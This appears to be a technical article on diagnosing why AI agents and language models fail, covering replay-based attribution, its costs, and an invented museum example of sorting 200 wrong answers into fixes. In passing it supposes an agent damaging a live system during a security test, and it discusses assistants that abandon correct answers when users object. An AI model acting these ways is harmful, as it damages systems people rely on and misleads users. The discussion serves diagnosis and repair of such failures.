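A log shows what happened before a failure but not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that labeling a finished log cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They cite a well-known catalogue of agent failures whose data show that agents often fail to verify their work in successful runs too. Someone who read only the failed logs could easily blame the missing check. Reading some successful logs as well takes little effort and is a way to catch this mistake.

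The step that a model handles worst is not always the one that matters most. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, split tasks about images and video into smaller questions and gave models the correct answers to some of them. On tasks that seemed to expose weak reasoning, supplying correct answers to the earlier questions removed 54% of the errors. Across the benchmark, supplying only the most useful earlier answer gave 84% of the benefit of supplying them all, and that answer was rarely the one models got wrong most often.

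A method can also score well at naming the decisive step because of patterns in how the runs were labelled. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always blames the last step. On three sets of customer-service failures, it was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading the runs. In most of these runs, the agent had stopped before finishing, and the step labelled as the error was the one where it stopped. In a larger set of 596 failures, only 66 contained a step that made the goal unreachable. On failures where replaying the actions confirmed such a step, the rule did little better than chance.

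Blaming the last step works less well on Who&When, but it was still right in 12% of the benchmark's hand-built systems, compared with 8.8% for the best method in the original paper. Canale and Soulis avoid this problem by scoring the result of a repair instead of agreement with a label. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step, its score fell from 45.2 points to 28.1.

Runs in which the agent stops before finishing also need a different fix, because no single action caused the failure. A check for unfinished work before the agent closes the task is more likely to help than correcting any one action.

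Long logs are harder still. Wang and colleagues note that in the original Who&When tests, step accuracy averaged about 15% on runs of ten steps and fell almost to zero on runs of nearly 100. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failures whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens. Models had to classify the first error that mattered, including whether the fault lay with the agent, its software, its environment or the grader. (As with single answers, the test itself may be at fault.)

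Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 on its first attempt, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Asking it three more times to look for evidence it had not yet read raised its score to 0.608, while asking it only to reconsider raised it to 0.479. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.356 to 0.569 with either request, so looking for new evidence did not always explain the gain. On short logs, where the models had already seen most of the evidence, further questions often made them switch to a wrong label, as asking "Are you sure?" can.

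### What replay costs and where it fails

Reading a failed run's log takes much less computation than testing its steps with reruns. The failed runs that Canale and Soulis used averaged 66 steps, and their logs averaged about 14,300 tokens. Testing one replacement at every step, with five reruns of the original step and five of the replacement, would take 660 partial runs. If each covered half the task on average, together they would take as much computation as 330 complete runs.

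The log is a sensible guide to which steps to replay. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that replays only when the cause is unclear from the log. The system then changes what the agent sees at one decision and compares the decisions that follow, without rerunning the whole task. In *HPFA*, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026) look for a successful run of the same task and test the steps where the failed run departed from it.

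Replays also have to use the agent that will carry out the repair. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, chose repairs for failed runs of Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. When they chose repairs using replays by the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the repaired runs succeeded 25 percentage points less often than when they used the 7B model's own replays. Twenty replays of each repair by the 14B model led to no better choices than two by the 7B model.

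A stronger model can recover from the mistake the investigator is trying to find. In one failed run, sending the agent to the fridge at the first step helped the 7B model most. The 14B model usually succeeded from that point without the repair, so the repair showed no benefit in its replays, and the same action looked better at step 20.

Replaying at temperature zero also led to worse choices of repair, partly because the agent then repeated its own mistakes. Even a later version of the same agent, trained further, was a poor substitute for the original, so developers can't assume old replay results still apply after an update.

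In a related test on ALFWorld failures, selected because some repair was known to help, repairs chosen by a model that read the log succeeded 53 percentage points less often than repairs chosen using the agent's own replays. The log did not show what was inside closed containers. When Liao and Liang gave the model this information, the gap fell to 19 points, but the model still picked the best place to intervene in only 47% of runs. Choosing repairs using three agent replays per repair lowered the success rate by only 7 points compared with using many more replays.

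The investigator must also restore the agent's environment accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored it and continued with a fixed set of actions. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved state left out the position of the random number generator. Restoring that as well removed every difference.

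Comparing restored copies only with each other would have missed this fault. But none of the differences changed whether the task succeeded, and no language model was choosing the actions, so the experiment does not show how often such faults lead to a wrong diagnosis. Outside a simulation, an investigator can restore a test database but cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email that a customer has since read.

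Rerunning a step also reruns everything after it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that redoing an early, harmless step can therefore seem to help, because the agent gets another chance at the later step that matters. Shah has the agent redo each step in turn and blames the latest one where a redo still clearly changes the outcome. In the Varnholt example, redoing step 1 or step 2 would help but redoing step 3 would not, so this rule also picks step 2.

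Some failures need two errors. Suppose an agent pays a wrong refund only if it both misreads the policy and skips a check. When the agent redoes either step, it repeats that step's error 30% of the time. A run with both errors always fails, so redoing either step alone cuts the failure rate from 100% to 30%, a reduction of 70 points. These two reductions add up to 140 points, but redoing both steps lowers the failure rate by only 91 points, to 9%.

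The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages each step's effect over the possible orders of correction. Either step removes 70 points if the agent redoes it first and 21 points (from 30% to 9%) if it redoes it second, so each gets 45.5 points and the two shares add up to 91. Shah's program came close, estimating 44 and 45 points in a simulated case with the same total. This shows the calculation works when the causes are built in, but Shah did not test it on real agents' failures with known causes. Either fix would prevent most of these wrong refunds, so a developer may need only the easier one.

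### When the explanation is about ability or belief

Sometimes the suspected cause, such as a lack of skill or a mistaken belief, affects the whole run. Replacing a single action cannot test for this, but the investigator can run two versions of the task that differ only in the suspected cause.

A model that repeats its own mistake may still be able to recognise it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which tested this with wrong claims in mathematics and logic. The researchers presented identically worded claims either as the model's own thoughts or as something from a user, a tool or stored memory. Models openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they were not presented as the model's own thoughts.

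Since the claims were identical, a lack of skill in mathematics or logic cannot explain that gap, and more training in either would be a poor way to close it. An easier fix to try is to show the model its own work as if someone else had written it. However, the test used single claims, so the effect may differ in a long agent run.

Lack of skill can also explain only some of an agent's failures. When a coding agent repairs several bugs in one project, each repair starts from the code left by earlier ones. *ChainSWE* (2026) compared this with resetting the code to a correct state before each bug. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs with resets and 36.5% without them. The inherited code accounted for 48% of the later failures, so blaming them all on weak programming would be wrong in almost half the cases.

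An investigator can test for a mistaken belief in the same way. Suppose an agent damages a live system during a security test, and its developer suspects the agent thought the system was a simulation. The developer can replay the run many times in a safe copy, with and without a line in the prompt saying the system is real. If the agent causes damage less often with the line, the belief was probably part of the cause.

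An unchanged rate of damage is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that the agent lacked one fact and would have behaved well with it. The agent may still have held a mistaken belief, because a model can read a statement in its prompt and not believe it. To separate these possibilities, the developer would need independent evidence of what the model took to be real in each run, and could then compare runs where it believed the statement with runs where it did not.

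Adding the line to the prompt is also easy, but without the replay the developer would not know whether it worked.

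## Worked example: choosing fixes for two hundred wrong answers

Suppose a museum has a language-model assistant that answers questions about the history of chemistry. (The museum and its figures are invented.) The staff test it on 1,000 questions, and it gets 200 wrong. They have time for only one or two fixes, so they need to choose which to make.

### Sorting the errors

The staff run the tests that take the least work first, since each one leaves fewer errors for the next. They start by checking each question and its answer key, because this takes no model runs and every later test depends on the key. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), for example, the human annotators were wrong in 13 of the 31 cases where GPT-4o disagreed with them.

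The tests for hidden letters and for deference take a few reruns of each question, and asking for facts one at a time takes more. The re-elicitation test comes last because it requires the most replies. Asking 110 questions in ten wordings, each with and without a chain of thought, takes 2,200 replies.

| Cause | Errors | Test | Suitable fix | Unsuitable fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty question, key or grader | 20 | Check the key against a source, and the grader on answers known to be right or wrong | Correct or remove the item | Any change to the model |
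| Letters hidden in tokens | 15 | Separate the letters and allow a chain of thought | Run code on the user's original text | Retrieval |
| Deference to the user | 30 | Repeat the question in new conversations, with and without the objection | Train on both good and bad corrections | Train only to resist objections |
| Reasoning error | 25 | Ask for each fact separately, then supply them all and repeat the question | Written steps or a calculator | More training text about the facts |
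| Failed recall | 50 | Ask in ten wordings, with and without a chain of thought | Chain of thought or retrieval | More copies of the same training text |
| Missing fact | 60 | Same test, but no version brings out the answer more often than guessing would | Supply a source, or have the model abstain | Reword the question or reason for longer |

Removing the 20 faulty items leaves 180 real errors and raises the assistant's score from 80% to 81.6% (800 of 980) without any change to the model.

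### What each fix would repair

The easiest fix to try is a line in the prompt telling the model to be factual. Suppose it corrects 25% of the 50 failed recalls and 2% of the 60 missing facts, rates within the ranges Simhi and colleagues measured. It then repairs $50 \times 0.25 + 60 \times 0.02 = 13.7$ answers, or about 14.

But the line also affects the 800 questions the model was getting right. If it spoils 2% of those answers, the museum loses 16 correct answers and gains only 14. To break even, the line must spoil no more than 1.7%. Even 2% may be optimistic, since a similar request made the small models in that study miss 4% to 12% of the questions they knew. Staff who tested the line only on the 200 wrong answers would see the 14 repairs and none of the losses.

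Retrieval looks much better. If the search finds the right page 70% of the time and the model then uses it correctly 80% of the time, 56% of the answers will be right. That fixes about 34 of the errors caused by missing facts and 28 of those caused by failed recall, or 62 in all. Even if the added pages also make 16 right answers wrong, the museum has a net gain of about 46 right answers.

We can't tell from this success why the answers were wrong. Missing facts made up about 55% of both the errors before the fix (60 of 110) and the repairs (34 of 62). The prompt line is a worse fix but more informative, because about nine in ten of its repairs would be failed recalls.

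The staff should measure the two steps of retrieval separately. Of the 110 questions, 33 fail because the search misses the page and about 15 because the model misuses the page, so improving the search could fix more of them. But finding a relevant page may not be enough. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined 143 questions on which a new search method missed a relevant passage that the old one had found. The model had answered 119 of them wrongly even with the old method's passages. These questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer often depends on several passages, so one relevant passage may not have contained everything the model needed.

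*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) separates four things that people often confuse: observed failures, their labels, their hidden causes, and the fixes. The museum has 200 observed failures and six labels. It cannot see the causes directly, and one label may cover several. For example, some "missing" facts may never have appeared in the training text, while others may have appeared once and left no usable trace. One fix can also cover more than one label. Retrieval covers two, and a tool that runs code covers the letter errors and any reasoning errors that are arithmetic mistakes.

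The effects of overlapping fixes do not simply add up. Suppose a chain of thought repairs half of the failed recalls, which is within the range that Calderon and colleagues found for facts a model has stored. That is 25 repairs, and retrieval's 28 would bring the total to 53, more than the 50 errors that exist. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by crediting each label only with its best fix. In counts, the total is

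$$\sum_i n_i \max_j r_{ij},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of errors with label $i$ and $r_{ij}$ is the share of them that fix $j$ removes. This gives 28 for failed recalls, which is cautious. If the two fixes succeed independently, together they repair $50 \times (1 - 0.44 \times 0.5) = 39$.

### How far to trust the counts

The 180 errors are a sample of those the assistant will make in future. Missing facts account for 60 of the 180, or 33%, with a 95% margin of error of $1.96\sqrt{0.33 \times 0.67/180}$, about 7 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be from 26% to 40%. The staff cannot be sure that missing facts are more common than failed recalls, because the difference of 10 errors has a margin of error of about 20.

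That margin assumes every label is right, but the 60 answers labeled as missing facts probably include some failed recalls. The table shows what happens if 12 of them are failed recalls and each fix also makes 16 right answers wrong.

| | As sorted | If 12 "missing" facts are failed recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt line, repairs | 13.7 | 16.5 |
| Prompt line, net change | −2.3 | +0.5 |
| Retrieval, repairs | 61.6 | 61.6 |
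| Retrieval, net change | +45.6 | +45.6 |

Misfiling 12 errors is enough to change the prompt line's result from a small loss to a tiny gain, with about 16 repairs against 16 losses. Even that gain may be overstated, because facts that ten wordings failed to bring out are probably harder to recall than the rest. Retrieval's gain is the same either way because it works equally well on both groups. If the museum is going to use retrieval, it has little reason to sort these 110 errors more finely. The distinction matters much more if it can't use retrieval.

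**Errors with two causes.** When an error has more than one cause, the order of the tests can also change the counts. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had Claude Sonnet 5 look for several kinds of failure in twelve models' answers to mathematics problems. Half of the 1,546 failures showed evidence of more than one kind, and a program gave each failure the first label that fitted. One label, for noticing a necessary part of the problem and then dropping or misusing it, covered between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures, depending on which labels the program tried first.

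Suppose that in 10 of the museum's 30 dropped answers, the model was also unreliable before the user objected, giving the right answer in only some wordings. We would then count 30 cases of deference and 50 failed recalls if we tested for deference first, but 20 and 60 if we tested for recall first. Training the model to handle objections better might leave those 10 answers wrong, because the model also has trouble recalling them. Finding every such overlap would require running every test on every error, but running every test on a random 40 errors would show whether overlaps are common enough to matter.

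**Disagreement between labellers.** Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Beesetty asked native speakers of the problems' languages to check some of Claude's labels. They agreed with Claude almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.93). On whether the model had noticed something and dropped it, they agreed 50.7% of the time, but 45.7% was expected by chance, so kappa was 0.09.

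The label was usable, since a second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66. The instructions were the main problem. Claude's prompt defined the label more broadly than the human instructions did and asked Claude to look for evidence of every failure in every answer. When Beesetty gave Claude the human instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the same 106 errors.

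Some of the disagreement came from faulty questions. The Bengali and Chinese translations of two problems about puppies left out the words "with spots", so the text supported an answer of 11%, but the answer key listed 89%. All twelve models scored zero on these versions. Claude attributed 27 of the 32 cases Beesetty checked to the models' reasoning, while the two groups of people attributed 4 and 8 to it.

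People disagree with one another as well. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people who labelled 60 failed agent runs reached a kappa of 0.47, and a model's agreement with them was slightly higher, at 0.54. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports human–model agreement of 0.72 and 0.81 on the names of failures. Models can therefore be useful labellers, but they can overlook problems. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a majority of three people judged 15.7% of a sample of questions to be faulty or ambiguous, while two models judged 2.6% and 10.5% to be so. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a model used only three of five available labels in 50 judgements, and the researchers replaced it with a person.

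Adding a second model may not help. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found that several models diagnosing school students' mathematics errors all tended to choose the same label, "conceptual gap", even when the evidence supported no diagnosis.

The museum can avoid much of this by basing its labels on whether a rerun gave the right answer, which people and models judge reliably. For the rest, two people should label the same errors separately from written definitions, then compare the fixes again using each person's counts. A disagreement matters if it changes which fix ranks first.

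### Testing the fix on fresh questions

The museum chose its fix using these 1,000 questions, so its results on them will probably overstate how well the fix works. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite the prompts of two smaller models over up to three rounds. Across 17 rewritten prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on questions used to choose the prompt and 5.2 points on new ones. In a separate test on legal questions, accuracy reached 95.3% when GPT-5 had seen the test questions while rewriting and 73.4% when it had not.

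The rewritten prompts also made some answers worse, which can't be seen from the average. On 393 general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini corrected 31 wrong answers but got 23 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. The museum should therefore count newly right and newly wrong answers separately.

It also needs a control that reruns the old prompt unchanged. Suppose the model answers 40 of the 180 questions correctly half of the time. Rerunning them would "repair" about 20 without any fix, which is more than the prompt line is supposed to achieve. Mitra and Mahmud found little such variation at temperature zero. When they ran one unchanged prompt twice on 42 questions, only one result changed, while a rewritten prompt changed ten. An assistant that samples at a higher temperature will usually vary more.

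A fresh set of 1,000 questions is large enough to test retrieval, which has an expected gain of 46 correct answers with a margin of error of about 13, but far too small to test the prompt line, which has an expected loss of 2 with a margin of about 10. Detecting a loss that small would take about 19,000 questions, which would hardly be worth the effort.

If retrieval works as expected, about 134 errors remain per 1,000 questions, including 16 new, undiagnosed ones. Missing facts fall to about 26 and failed recalls to 22, so the 30 cases of deference become the largest known group. The staff should sort the errors again before choosing the next fix. When Jiang and colleagues kept using an old diagnosis, their model did worse than without one.

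### Waiting for the next model

The museum could instead wait for a better model. Models are improving quickly, and a fix for one may be useless for the next. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that software built around a model encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. Willison, in notes on a talk with Anthropic's Claude Code team, reports that adding examples to a system prompt, once standard advice, is no longer best practice for models such as Fable 5.

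This is a good argument for some of the museum's errors. A stronger model may well remove most of the 25 reasoning errors and 15 letter errors, and some of the failed recalls. But no new model can correct the 20 faulty items, and none will have been trained on a birth date that exists only in the museum's archive. Unless the staff sort the errors, they won't know which ones a new model might fix.

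A new model may also get questions wrong that the old one got right. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared versions of the same model by asking each the same 2,000 questions ten times. Qwen 3 was 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it did reliably worse on 12.7% of the questions and better on 15.3%. Llama 3.1 also beat Llama 3 overall but did worse in physics. Some losses are expected, because on a question the old model always got right, the new one can only match it or do worse. Chance could account for Qwen's losses but not Llama's.

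Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs that would identify such losses in advance, but none worked best across all tasks and updates. Both studies used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the losses may be smaller in leading models. The museum would still need to test for them before switching.

Arbuzov and colleagues argue more strongly against waiting, on the grounds that general training is an inefficient way to remove the rare failures of one particular use. They argue that each new kind of failure takes many more observed failures to find, and estimate that finding five more kinds takes about 15 times as many. This estimate adds little to the museum's decision because it depends on an assumed growth law that nobody has yet measured within a single use.

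When a new model arrives, the staff can run the sorted questions several times with each fix on and off, and drop any fix that no longer helps. Repeated runs matter because a quarter of the changes that a single run flagged in Cacioli's Llama comparison were not reliable. In the meantime, the museum can correct its faulty items and add retrieval, since neither depends on what the next model can do. It can leave the reasoning errors until it has tried that model, unless a wrong answer could do serious harm before then.
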